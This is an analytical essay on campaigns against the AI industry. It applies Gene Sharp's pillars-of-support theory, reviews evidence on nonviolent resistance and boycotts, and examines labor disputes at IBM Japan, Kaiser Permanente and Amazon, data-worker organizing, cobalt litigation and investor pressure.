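Kapoor and colleagues consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects on society will come only as fast as people and organizations change, which is slowly. Two of them wrote earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that even electricity and the internet are "normal" technologies in this sense. In their November article, they announce STABL, a nonprofit that will study what stands between a new capability and its results.

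Drug development is their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because regulators want to know whether a drug is safe. Technological determinists, a group in which the article includes many AI chief executives, tend to ignore such obstacles or assume that a superintelligence will remove them. Kapoor and colleagues find the same assumption among some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the growth of AI capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. Other people recognize the obstacles but go no further, whereas the three researchers would also ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing without making it less safe.

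If they are right, the public has more influence than either Andreessen or Mechanize allows. However quickly a model improves, hospitals, courts and schools still have to decide whether and how to use it, and they can decide differently in different places. If recursive self-improvement goes as fast as Amodei fears, that influence may not last long. The evidence so far is mixed. Amodei reports that AI is already speeding up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its progress on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

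Their article challenges parts of the resistance. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to treating the existing order as a goal in itself, and they give bans on AI legal advice as an example. Their objection is relevant to a case on the list. The Kaiser Permanente mental health workers' union backs a California bill that would forbid AI systems to offer therapy unless a licensed professional remains responsible. The bill could protect patients from chatbots that respond badly to suicidal people. It also protects therapists from competition, and it raises the question of what would happen to patients who already wait as long as four months for an appointment.

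## The theory of pillars of support, applied to companies

The AI Resist List's claim that the industry relies on the public's "tacit consent" is based on a theory of power that the American political scientist Gene Sharp developed for people living under dictatorships. Hao's team took the theory from the campaign group Choose Democracy and applied it to an industry. Researchers have tested the theory on several hundred campaigns against governments, but there is much less evidence on companies.

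### From Sharp to Choose Democracy

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) argues that rulers get all their power from other people, through six sources: authority, the number of people who obey, those people's skills, intangible factors such as a shared faith or a habit of submission, material resources, and the ability to punish. Even punishment requires police who will carry it out and a public that fears it. If enough people stop cooperating for long enough, the ruler no longer has power.

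Refusal works only if it is widespread and people keep it up while the government punishes them. They also need organizations, such as unions, churches or towns, because a ruler can deal with isolated individuals one by one. Their success depends on how many people and institutions refuse and how much the ruler needs them. Sharp counts nearly 200 methods of struggle, including vigils, strikes, boycotts and sit-ins. Because he also includes alternative economic institutions, even some of the AI Resist List's "Possible Futures" arguably count.

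Robert Helvey was near the end of a thirty-year career in the US Army when he met Sharp at Harvard. Until then he had associated nonviolence with "peaceniks and draft dodgers." He changed his mind when Sharp introduced it as a way to seize political power, or deny it to others, that didn't require pacifism. In *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict*, Helvey (2004) calls the organizations and institutions through which a government gets its six sources of power "pillars of support." He discusses the police, the military, civil servants, the media, business, young people, workers and religious organizations.

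Helvey's pillars are made up of people who can change sides, but several of the AI list's nine pillars are closer to Sharp's sources of power. Data can't change sides, for example, so an organizer has to work out who supplies it and whether they can stop. Helvey treats companies as one of a government's supports, while Hao's team reverses this and treats government policy as one of the companies' supports.

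Choose Democracy began in 2020 as a volunteer group, after President Trump warned that he might reject an unfavorable election result. It says it trained tens of thousands of people in how to respond to a coup. Its director, Daniel Hunter, explains the theory in *Practical Advice for Reclaiming Democracy*, a Kettering Foundation podcast interview. He objects to headlines that credit Trump with building detention centers, since Trump doesn't "lift hammers." Architects, carpenters and electricians build them, and each could refuse. Hunter cares about what these people do, whatever they privately think of the president.

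### How one defection leads to another

Civil servants depend on the government for their living, so Helvey thinks few of them can oppose it openly until other pillars have clearly weakened. The first group to refuse therefore takes the biggest risk, while each later group risks less and has more reason to want to be on the winning side.

The standard example is the fall of Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000. The opposition movement Otpor taught the theory to all its members and spent a long time trying to win over the police. According to Hunter in the Kettering Foundation interview, members visited the homes of officers who had beaten them badly, held up pictures of the injured where the neighbors could see, and told the officers they could still change sides. They also held a day of remembrance and read out the names of both dead police officers and dead protesters. After Milošević refused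 to accept his election defeat, tens of thousands of people went to the capital, and the security forces didn't shoot.

Hunter thinks that talking to people in a pillar produces more defections than marching does. Helvey adds that the army held back because the movement was clearly winning and officers wanted a place under the next government. Both explanations could be right. *CANVAS Core Curriculum* (Popovic, Djinovic and colleagues, 2007) turned the approach into a training course, which teaches that organizations may leave the opponent and then start helping the movement.

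### The evidence from campaigns against governments

According to the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Nonviolent Action*, nonviolent resistance is "twice as effective as armed struggle" at achieving major political goals. The best-known source for this claim is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They classified each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counted it as a success only if it achieved its full stated aim, normally within a year of its peak. By this standard, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded.

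They attribute this largely to the number of people who take part. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active members, roughly four times as many as the average violent one. Older people can join a boycott but probably not a guerrilla unit. Size also helps because soldiers are less willing to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives.

The comparison isn't an experiment, so it would overstate how well peaceful methods work if people tend to choose them where the government already looks weak. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this by controlling for the type and strength of the regime, and the advantage remained. Peaceful campaigns that failed early are also easy to miss, since they leave fewer traces than a war. Critics such as Alexei Anisin have pointed out that many of the "nonviolent" campaigns included riots. The finding is good evidence that mass unarmed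 campaigns can beat governments, but the exact ratio is less certain.

Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed once at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. Activists quickly turned this into the "3.5 percent rule." In 2020 Chenoweth published two exceptions: a revolt in Brunei in 1962 and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011, in which more than 6 percent of the population took part. Few campaigns reach 3.5 percent, and many succeeded with fewer people. The other 96.5 percent still matter. Helvey thinks a campaign needs majority support, and a movement that can bring 3.5 percent of a country into the streets probably has many more sympathizers at home.

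Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65 percent succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 percent did after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8 percent. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7 percent of the population to 1.3 percent over the same period. Governments had learned from earlier uprisings, and movements relied more on marches, which are easy to organize online, than on strikes. Both show a government how many people are angry, but general strikes also disrupt services such as trains.

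### Objections to Sharp

The oldest objection to the theory is that people often keep a system going without consenting to it. Brian Martin argued in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989) that dividing society into rulers and subjects leaves out structures such as capitalism and bureaucracy, in which most people both give orders and take them. The list's phrase "tacit consent" has the same problem. An office worker whose employer requires her to use a chatbot contributes to the industry's growth, but it would be odd to say she agreed to it.

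Johan Galtung, the Norwegian peace researcher, found a different weakness in Sharp's theory, which assumes that the ruler needs the ruled. A government that wants a people's land but not their labor loses nothing when they strike. Galtung thought such a group has to reach its opponent through a chain of other people, ending with some whom the opponent does need. This lack of direct leverage is a serious problem for many people on the AI list. Congolese villagers who live beside a mine, for example, have almost nothing that a laboratory in San Francisco needs, so they have to persuade its customers, its staff or a government.

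Sharp's critics on the left also distrust his connections. *Change Agent*, an essay in the online journal Nonsite, charges that his Albert Einstein Institution had close ties to the American defense and intelligence world. The institution's regular funders included the National Endowment for Democracy, which distributes US government money, and Helvey was one of its consultants. Helvey's book acknowledges a grant from the U.S. Institute of Peace. These facts are a good reason to ask which governments the institution chose to help people resist, but they aren't evidence of whether strikes work. Trade unions were using strikes long before Sharp was born.

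### What changes when the opponent is a company

Sharp expected his theory to apply beyond governments. He wrote that the opponent is often a "non-state body" backed by the state. Like a government, a company depends on other people for nearly everything: investors for money, customers for income, staff for skills, suppliers for machines and officials for permits. Its punishments are much weaker than a dictator's. It can dismiss an employee or sue a critic, but it can't imprison a boycotter, so people should find it easier to stop cooperating with a company than with a dictator like Milošević.

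Companies can go elsewhere, unlike Serbia's government, which couldn't move to another country when Serbians stopped obeying it. A developer who loses a permit in one county can apply in the next. Helvey notes that companies have weakened unions by threatening to move jobs to places where labor is cheaper. Companies can also replace people more easily. A large company may have thousands of investors and millions of customers, and it can lose many of them without much trouble, whereas a dictator has only one army.

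This is why the 3.5 percent rule makes little sense for a company. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and 35 million of them leave in protest. If most of them used the free version, the company may save money, because it pays for the computing behind every answer. The rule comes from campaigns in which a huge crowd made soldiers and officials doubt the government's future. A user who deletes an app doesn't have that effect unless other people hear about it.

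Competition is a further problem for Hao's team, because they oppose a whole industry. If customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI loses a pillar but the industry loses nothing. A boycott of one company can still get that company to change a policy. To slow the whole industry, people would have to withdraw something that every company needs and none can get elsewhere.

Campaigns against companies, however, usually ask for less than the campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied, which sought to remove a government entirely. No government readily agrees to that, but a company may give in on one contract or product because fighting would cost more than conceding.

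### What protests and boycotts do to companies

The best-known study of how investors react to protest is by the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2007), who examined protests against American corporations reported in The New York Times between 1962 and 1990. For each protest, they compared the change in the company's share price with the change they would have expected given the rest of the market. Shares typically fell by 0.4 to 1 percent more than expected. The effect was larger when newspapers covered the protest heavily and when it concerned workers or consumers, on whom the company directly depended. It was smaller for companies that had already received a lot of coverage, presumably because investors knew more about them.

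For a company worth $1 trillion, a fall of that size would be $4 billion to $10 billion, but big technology shares often move that much in a day for no clear reason. The study also covers only protests that reached a national newspaper, which most never do, and only companies with publicly traded shares. OpenAI and Anthropic grew large on private investment, so they had no public share price for a protest to affect during those years.

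King later studied boycotts that got national press attention between 1990 and 2005 and found that the company made some concession in about a quarter of them. Companies whose reputations were already declining were more likely to give in, which suggests that executives worried about reputation at least as much as lost sales. Studies of share prices are less encouraging for activists. Koku, Akhigbe and Springer (1997) found that share prices rose slightly, on average, after boycotts and threats of boycotts. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found that the campaign for investors to leave apartheid South Africa had no clear effect on the share prices of the companies involved; when pension funds sold their shares, other investors bought them.

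Hunter's own examples show how hard it is to identify the cause. In the Kettering Foundation interview, he recommends boycotts of Target, which had cut its diversity programs, and of Avelo, an airline that flew deportees for the US government. Target's sales fell in 2025 for reasons that, according to the company, included tariffs, nervous consumers and the reaction to its decision. It didn't restore the programs. Avelo said in January 2026 that it would stop the deportation flights because they didn't bring in enough reliable revenue. The airline didn't credit the boycott, though it may have contributed.

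None of these studies is about AI companies. They suggest that public pressure sometimes gets a specific concession from a company that cares about its reputation, and that it rarely does lasting financial harm.

### Which pillar of an AI company is hardest to replace?

Advanced chips are probably the hardest pillar for an AI company to replace. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of them. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A rival would need many years and tens of billions of dollars to catch up with either. An AI company that lost access to new chips could keep using the ones it had, but it would soon fall behind.

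Only governments and a few executives can withhold the chips. The executives make a great deal of money by selling them. Governments can forbid the sale, and the United States has restricted sales to China in this way. So the pillar can be withdrawn, but members of the public, such as residents of New Mexico, can't do it because they don't supply the chips.

Skilled staff are the next candidate, and those at OpenAI have already shown their power. The company's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned as chief executive less than a week after his dismissal. This fits Sharp's theory well because nearly all the staff refused to cooperate at once, the board couldn't replace them, and its formal authority was useless without them.

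But the employees were defending the chief executive who had led the company's rapid growth. Another employer was ready to hire them, and many had valuable shares to protect. Staff who wanted OpenAI to grow more slowly would probably be fewer, and they would be acting against their own financial interest. Employees may also lose their power as AI does more of the programming and research at these companies. Each becomes easier to replace, so Galtung's objection starts to apply to engineers as well as villagers.

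Individual customers and investors are easier to replace, though a general loss of confidence among investors would hurt every company that borrows to build. The companies already have much of the data. Data center sites fall somewhere in between, because any single site can be replaced but local people often have a formal say over each one. Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI* calls these communities a "pivotal chokepoint." It argues that companies have made enormous investments before their products earn a profit, so even a delay could make those investments fail.

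That is plausible for a company with heavy debts and little income, which has to start earning on schedule, but a company with large profits from other businesses can wait. The people who cause a delay also can't control what happens next. Weaker companies may fail, leaving the strongest with less competition. The best target is a pillar that is hard for companies to replace and that the public can withhold. Staff and building sites partly meet both conditions, while chips meet only the first and free chatbot accounts only the second.

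### Violence and "anti-tech extremism"

Sharp recommended nonviolence for practical reasons. Violence frightens away most of the people a movement needs and makes the police and officials the movement hopes to win over feel threatened. Helvey therefore wants every participant to follow a code of conduct. He is especially strict about young people, whose courage he admires but who may behave like thugs if provoked.

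Not all opponents of data centers have kept to this. In 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indiana politician who had supported data centers. In September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local officials in several disputes and arrests of residents at public meetings. Shooting at someone's house is a crime that could easily kill a child. It is also a poor way to persuade a council, because the other members then have to think about their families' safety and may well stop meeting opponents in person.

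The best evidence on how voters react comes from the 1960s. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968. Riots were less common where it rained, so he could compare places that differed partly by chance. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans that November, possibly enough to decide the election. Peaceful protests earlier in the decade had tended to help the Democrats. Experiments by Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022) found that a radical faction can make a moderate one look more reasonable. But the moderates benefit only if the public can tell the two factions apart, and officials don't always try to distinguish them.

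American law-enforcement agencies have been warning about "anti-technology extremists." According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried...*, WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. One intelligence office warned that protests against AI could lead to civil unrest or attacks on data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Extremism researchers have raised similar concerns, for instance in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026).

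One of the bulletins is public, and its evidence is weak. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained an alert that a Philadelphia fusion center had sent to agencies around the country in December 2025, and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later confirmed that it was genuine. The center thought that violent extremists were "likely interested" in data centers, but acknowledged that it had no specific information about any plans in the area. Its evidence included an unnamed internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme and references to the fictional war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. The center also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful assembly, so a noisy but lawful protest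 could count as a warning sign.

The police have a duty to investigate people who threaten to burn down buildings, and the Indiana shooting showed that the danger is real. But the label "anti-tech" covers too many people. Velislava Hillman and Nick Couldry, writing for ZNetwork, point out that a teacher who doubts that chatbots help children learn has little in common with a novelist suing over copyright or a town worried about its water. Once officials call all of them "anti-tech," they can treat a complaint about water as a security problem and never answer it. Hillman and Couldry blame the companies and investors who benefit from the label, but they don't show that any company asked for it. Police intelligence units have a long record of overreach without such help. In 2010, Pennsylvania's governor apologized after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on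 groups that included opponents of fracking.

The federal government went further in September 2026. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, including at demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning named no particular protests, but Klippenstein concludes that it was aimed at opponents of AI, because Trump had begun posting two days earlier that a Chinese conspiracy was behind the opposition. The timing makes this inference reasonable but not certain. In Sharp's terms, the warning is a sanction, and it works only if people fear it. Cautious people with jobs and families are the most likely to stay home, and their presence makes a movement large and keeps it peaceful.

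## Pressure through workers, minerals and money

An AI company needs engineers to design its models and far more people, usually hired through contractors, to prepare the data. It needs computers, which contain copper, tantalum, gold and a little cobalt. It also needs investors until its products earn enough to cover its costs. The AI Resist List has a pillar for each of these inputs: labor, resource extraction and funding.

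Few of the listed groups have tried to withhold labor, minerals or money from an AI company, though in theory the people who supply these can. Most asked an employer, a court or a government for something specific, and their success depended largely on whether anyone had a duty to respond. Some work for organizations that use AI rather than those that build the big models. *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (Hayes, 2026) argues that employers use AI to "surveil, control, and devalue" workers far more often than to eliminate them. The disputes at IBM Japan and Kaiser Permanente are mostly about such uses.

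### IBM Japan's pay software

In August 2019 IBM Japan told its staff that Watson, its AI system, would help managers set their pay. JMITU, a union of metal, manufacturing and information workers, asked in collective bargaining which facts about an employee Watson considered and what it proposed to managers. IBM refused, saying that the information was not meant to be disclosed and that Watson was only a support tool, according to *Japan* (2022), the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the dispute.

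The union's lawyer named four dangers: invasion of privacy, more discrimination, evaluations that nobody can explain, and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion too readily. IBM Japan (2022) replied that the AI's information "does not lead straight to salary adjustments." That doesn't rule out automation bias, because a manager who sees the machine's proposal before forming an opinion may well adopt it, even though the manager formally makes the decision.

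JMITU could not have won this by striking. It had about 8,000 members nationally but only about 120 in its IBM branch, according to figures that the Tokyo Metropolitan Government published in a separate case. What it had was Japanese labor law, under which an employer must bargain in good faith with any union that has members on its staff, however few. In April 2020 JMITU petitioned Tokyo's labor relations commission, a public body that can order employers to comply. (The English version of the union's own statement puts the petition in August 2019, which is a mistake.)

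The two sides settled on 1 August 2024, more than four years later. JMITU's *AI不当労働行為事件勝利和解* (2024), a statement whose title announces a "victory settlement," lists four terms:

- IBM tells the union the titles of all the items the AI considers in a pay review.
- IBM explains how those items relate to the criteria in its wage rules.
- When the union questions a member's pay cut, low rating or missing raise and gives specific reasons, IBM discloses what the AI proposed, as far as the union needs it to clear up the question.
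- IBM negotiates in good faith over any later doubts about the method.

HCAMag's *'Remarkable': IBM Japan ordered to disclose AI's role in personnel evaluation* reports that there were forty items. The headline's "ordered" is wrong, since IBM agreed to the terms. Yosuke Minaguchi, a lawyer for the union, said he had never heard of a union and a company making disclosure rules for AI.

IBM wouldn't explain why it settled, but it had a recent reason to expect defeat. A few months earlier, the same commission had ordered it to explain why it paid rehired workers over 60 only 170,000 yen a month (about $1,100 at the time), according to Japan Press Weekly's *IBM Japan's refusal to explain unfairly-low wages for over 60-year-old workers* (2024). That case was still before the national commission in March 2026, so settling probably also saved JMITU some years.

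The terms are narrower than the word "victory" suggests. The union must keep the item titles from third parties, according to JMITU's *AI不当労働行為事件都労委で勝利和解!*, so other workplaces that use similar software can't learn from them. The titles also don't show how heavily the system weighs each item. An employee could know that "skills" count but not whether they matter more or less than sales. The union concedes this in its statement, calling the fairness of the AI's judgments the next problem.

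The settlement also didn't raise anyone's pay by itself. In its branch newsletter, *かいな* (2026), the union JMITU demanded a 10 percent raise and reported that it was holding a strike vote. The main demands in that issue don't mention AI. In the union's survey of staff at IBM Japan and its spinoff Kyndryl Japan, 69 percent named wages as a source of worry or dissatisfaction.

JMITU predicted that the agreement would spread to other employers. Japan's main business federation, Keidanren (2026), has since advised companies to use AI in personnel departments only to support human decisions, and to ensure transparency. It uses IBM Japan as one of its examples. The advice is in line with what the union wanted, although Japanese companies have other reasons to be careful, including foreign laws.

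### Two disputes at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente is a large Californian health care organization that insures and treats patients. Its mental health workers have had two disputes with it, and AI played a very different role in each.

The strike on the list took place in Southern California and lasted 196 days, until May 2025. The bargaining unit had nearly 2,400 therapists, psychologists, social workers and psychiatric nurses. In *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract* (2025), their union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, names time for patient care, wages and pensions as the three core issues. The announcement doesn't mention AI. Molnar gives AI more prominence because the strikers devoted a day of their hunger strike to it and complained about software that sorts patients in place of a clinician.

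The strikers won five guaranteed hours a week, up from two, for full-time therapists to do tasks such as answering patients' messages and planning treatment. Pay rises by 20 percent over four years, and a new pension plan guarantees some retirement income. With a day of voting left, members had voted 1,799 to 24 for the contract. Kaiser had not bargained between late October and mid-January. Talks sped up only near the end, after eight workers had gone without food for five days and with two prominent mediators taking part. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the hunger strike from that of the mediators or of six months without the strikers' work.

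The workers also seem to have won limits on AI. According to KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*, the union said the Southern California contract restricts AI to helping therapists with documentation and other background tasks. If so, a strike over hours and pensions produced one of the more concrete restrictions on AI among the listed cases.

In Northern California, AI was the main issue. About 2,400 Kaiser therapists struck there for a day on 18 March 2026, and more than 23,000 nurses joined them, Newsday reported. One complaint was about an app on which patients answer four questions about anxiety and depression. Jess Metzinger, a Kaiser therapist, told KTVU that the app replaced a 15-minute call with a licensed therapist. Kaiser denied that AI would replace human assessment or make decisions about care. In a message to staff, Kaiser Permanente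 (2026) said it had increased its number of licensed mental health clinicians in the region by 25 percent in five years.

That figure is relevant but doesn't settle the matter, because a company can hire more therapists for treatment while taking therapists off the first call. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) reports fewer triage staff, dangerous delays and missed diagnoses, but its evidence comes largely from the workers. Comparing patients screened by the app with patients screened by a therapist would be much more informative than either side's claims.

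Kaiser then offered a committee of managers, clinicians and union representatives to give "input and recommendations" on AI in mental health care, but NUHW rejected it. *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation* (Sims and Smith, 2026) presented the rejection to employees as a refusal to engage, and noted that Kaiser had agreed to comparable committees with other unions. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* describes one such agreement, with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, as a landmark. The union's position still makes sense, because management can ignore a committee's recommendation, while a union can take a breach of contract to an arbitrator. NUHW's southern members already had contract language.

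Holding out is expensive for the members. By June they had worked more than eight months without a contract or a general raise, and the 17.5 percent raise Kaiser offered over the life of the contract would not be retroactive. After 34 bargaining sessions, the two sides agreed to mediation. In July, clinicians criticized proposed contract terms before San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, saying the terms would let Kaiser expand AI while laying off staff (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Supervisors Hold Hearing on Kaiser's Push to Expand AI Use*). The board later adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit AI in mental health services (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). The resolution can embarrass the company, but the city can't set the terms of Kaiser's labor contracts. The dispute was apparently still open in September 2026.

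### The Amazon letter

The Amazon employees are closer to the list's idea of a pillar because many of them build the technology. The group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published their open letter in November 2025. The letter's three demands concerned dirty energy, a say for employees, and the use of AI for violence, surveillance or deportation.

The 1,000-odd signers were fewer than one in a thousand of Amazon's staff, and no union bargained for them on these issues, so the company had no duty to reply. American law protects employees who jointly complain about their working conditions, even without a union. Protection is much weaker for employees who object to their employer's choice of customers, as the signers did in their third demand. They could therefore press Amazon only through bad publicity and the possibility that some of them would quit.

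There are no reports that Amazon has accepted any of the demands. In January 2026 it announced 16,000 more job cuts, and soon afterward it planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI. The letter may have helped someone argue their case inside the company, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### Data workers in Nairobi and outsourcing staff in the Philippines

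Data workers produce the examples that models learn from. They may draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs, choose the better of two chatbot answers, or label descriptions of sexual abuse so that a filter can recognize them. Some work in offices for outsourcing companies at an hourly or monthly wage, while others work from home through a platform and earn a set amount per task.

Both kinds of pay can be very low. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyans who labeled toxic text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Advertised rates on platforms can be misleading because workers usually aren't paid for reading instructions, waiting for tasks or doing work that the client rejects. Someone who earns 5 cents for each one-minute task makes $3 an hour, but only $2 if 20 minutes of the hour are unpaid.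 Doctors and lawyers who check answers in their own fields can earn $100 an hour or more, so bargaining power varies widely among data workers.

Nairobi's Data Labelers Association represents some of the AI industry's badly paid workers. Data labelers founded it, and it grew to nearly 900 members by May 2026. It wants fair conditions, transparent contracts and recognition of how mentally and emotionally demanding the work is. Molnar credits it with mental health support for its members but mentions no agreement on pay. Such an agreement would be hard to get because members who work for several platforms have no single employer to bargain with, and a platform can leave. Remotasks, owned by the American company Scale AI, cut off its Kenyan workers in March 2024 with very little warning.

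Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a former content moderator and a licensed clinical psychologist, interviewed other moderators at length and designed a program to address the damage the work does. It combines psychotherapy, expressive arts, peer support and community healing. The pilot is meant to help 20 to 50 workers in Kenya, and the aim is to build a larger program if it goes well.

The need is real. In 2024 a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, most of them with severe symptoms. The moderators were suing Meta and its contractor at the time, and the psychiatrist had no comparison group, so the figure can't be applied to moderators in general. But it would be surprising if months of watching killings did no harm.

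Malgwi's program provides care, which is worth having for its own sake. It seems a little odd to list it as pressure on the AI industry, because it makes no demands on companies and withholds nothing from them. It could even save the industry money if charities end up paying for treatment that contractors ought to provide. It might add to the pressure indirectly by keeping people well enough to organize or testify.

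CODE AI, the Coalition of Digital Employees – Artificial Intelligence, brings together several organizations of digital workers in the Philippines. It focuses mainly on the outsourcing industry, where Filipinos answer customers' calls and do office work for foreign companies. It documents the harm AI does there, tries to hold employers accountable and wants workers represented when the government makes AI policy.

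The industry employs close to two million Filipinos, so politicians should take an interest. Employers are harder to pressure, because their foreign clients decide how much work to send and can buy a chatbot instead. A strike might speed up the switch to chatbots. Molnar describes the coalition's aims but reports no law or agreement that it has won, so for now its main achievement is having formed. Whether AI is eliminating these jobs is a separate question.

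### Congo's cobalt and the American courts

Friends of the Congo, an American advocacy group, works with communities around Congolese mines and has supported families who want technology companies to answer for their children's deaths. The best-known lawsuit of this kind is Doe v. Apple, which the human rights group International Rights Advocates filed in Washington in December 2019 against Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla. The group represented Congolese families whose children had died or been severely injured in cobalt mines, some of them when tunnels collapsed.

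The families relied on an American trafficking law. It lets victims of forced labor sue a company that knowingly benefits from "participation in a venture" that uses such labor. The families argued that the companies knew about child labor in the mines and participated in such a venture by buying the cobalt.

A federal judge dismissed the case in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2024. The appeals court accepted that the families had suffered an injury for which they could seek damages. But the court held that buying an unspecified amount of cobalt through a global supply chain is an ordinary purchase and doesn't make the buyer part of a venture with the mine. The families received no damages, and because the case never reached trial, no jury heard evidence about what the companies knew.

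In 2024 the European Union tried to create the duty that the American court didn't find, by adopting a law requiring large companies to look for such abuses among their suppliers. Governments then narrowed the law and postponed it to 2029.

AI is responsible for only a small share of cobalt mining. According to the Cobalt Institute, an industry body, batteries use about three quarters of the world's cobalt. Electric vehicles are the largest single use, at more than 40 percent, and phones and laptops account for much of the remaining battery use. The institute doesn't give a separate share for AI. AI hardware contains only traces of cobalt, and data centers use it mainly in backup batteries, many of which are cobalt-free.

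By a rough calculation, a one-gigawatt data center would need about 83,000 kilowatt-hours of batteries to run on them for five minutes, as much as 1,400 electric cars carry. If all the batteries were a cobalt-rich type, with 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour, they would contain about 17 tonnes of it. The world uses over 200,000 tonnes of cobalt a year, so even 100 such sites built in a single year would take less than 1 percent of that.

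Cobalt is therefore a poor choice for a campaign about AI, though there may be good reasons to campaign about cobalt itself. Copper and coltan, which Molnar also mentions, are better choices. Copper carries the power in a data center, and coltan is the ore of tantalum, which is used in components on circuit boards. Nelson (2025), in *RARE/EARTH*, also includes Chilean copper mining in her description of AI's "hidden architecture." But cars, power grids and consumer electronics use these metals too, and mine operators don't know which customers their metal will reach.

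Congo can withhold cobalt from the world market because it mines around 70 percent of the supply. Its government halted exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October. The price more than doubled. But ministers did this to raise prices and revenue, and the villagers had no say in it. A higher price may also lead more people into dangerous informal mining, and it gives battery makers another reason to switch to cobalt-free batteries.

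### Holding back money

In their launch articles, the makers don't identify any entry under the funding pillar. Molnar's cases concern courts, workers, communities, mines and the way people talk about AI, and Ruth and Meyers name funding only as a category. Campaigns that those articles don't mention show how financial pressure is supposed to work.

Pension funds are one target of this pressure. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* identifies 32 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose generative AI has current or possible military uses. It also examines who invests in these companies and whether pension fund managers properly check the human rights records of their investments. A teacher who objects to military AI may unknowingly invest in it through a pension.

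If a fund sells shares it already owns, another investor buys them, as in the apartheid campaign, and the company loses no money. If the fund declines to buy new shares or bonds, the company has to raise that money elsewhere, perhaps at a higher cost. New borrowing is therefore the better target, and AI companies have done a lot of it. Meta alone sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. But a bond sale that large attracts many buyers, so a few ethical funds refusing to take part would make little difference.

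Investors can also keep their shares and vote. Voting gives them little power at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre points out that many AI startups are private, so ordinary shareholders cannot influence them.

QuitGPT puts pressure on OpenAI through its customers by asking them to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, its organizers say they started it after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports Trump. They believe that pressure from the public and employees affects such companies, and they mention some big resignations since the launch, but that doesn't establish that the campaign caused them. If a million subscribers paying $20 a month left for a year, OpenAI would lose $240 million.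 That is about 1 percent of its annual revenue, which had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, so executives would notice the loss but it wouldn't stop a data center.

### Does a legal forum make the difference?

Unions with a contract to negotiate and a public body to hear their complaints generally did better than unorganized people with a letter, as one would expect. JMITU, with about 120 members at IBM, got four written commitments, while a letter from ten times as many people at Amazon has produced no results.

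However, having a forum isn't enough. The Congolese families had one and lost, because the judges found that the law they invoked didn't cover companies that only bought the cobalt. JMITU, by contrast, had a law that plainly required IBM to bargain. NUHW's northern members also have the right to bargain with Kaiser, as their southern colleagues did, but 34 sessions produced no agreement. American law requires Kaiser to negotiate but not to agree. The southern workers had struck for 196 days and the northern workers for one, which may largely explain why the northern workers got no agreement.

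What a group asks for also matters. IBM lost little by telling a small union the titles of forty items in confidence, but Amazon would have had to change its energy supply and give up customers to meet the demands it faced.

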